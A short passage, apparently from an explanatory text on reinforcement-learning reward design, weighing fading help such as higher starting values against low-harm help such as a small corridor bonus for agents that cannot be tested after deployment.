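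If nobody can run such tests after deployment, the designer can choose help that fades, such as higher starting values, or help that does little harm, such as the small bonus in the corridor. Neither would have helped the short-lived fish-or-bait agent as much as a reward designed for it, but that agent could lose at most a few hundred points.
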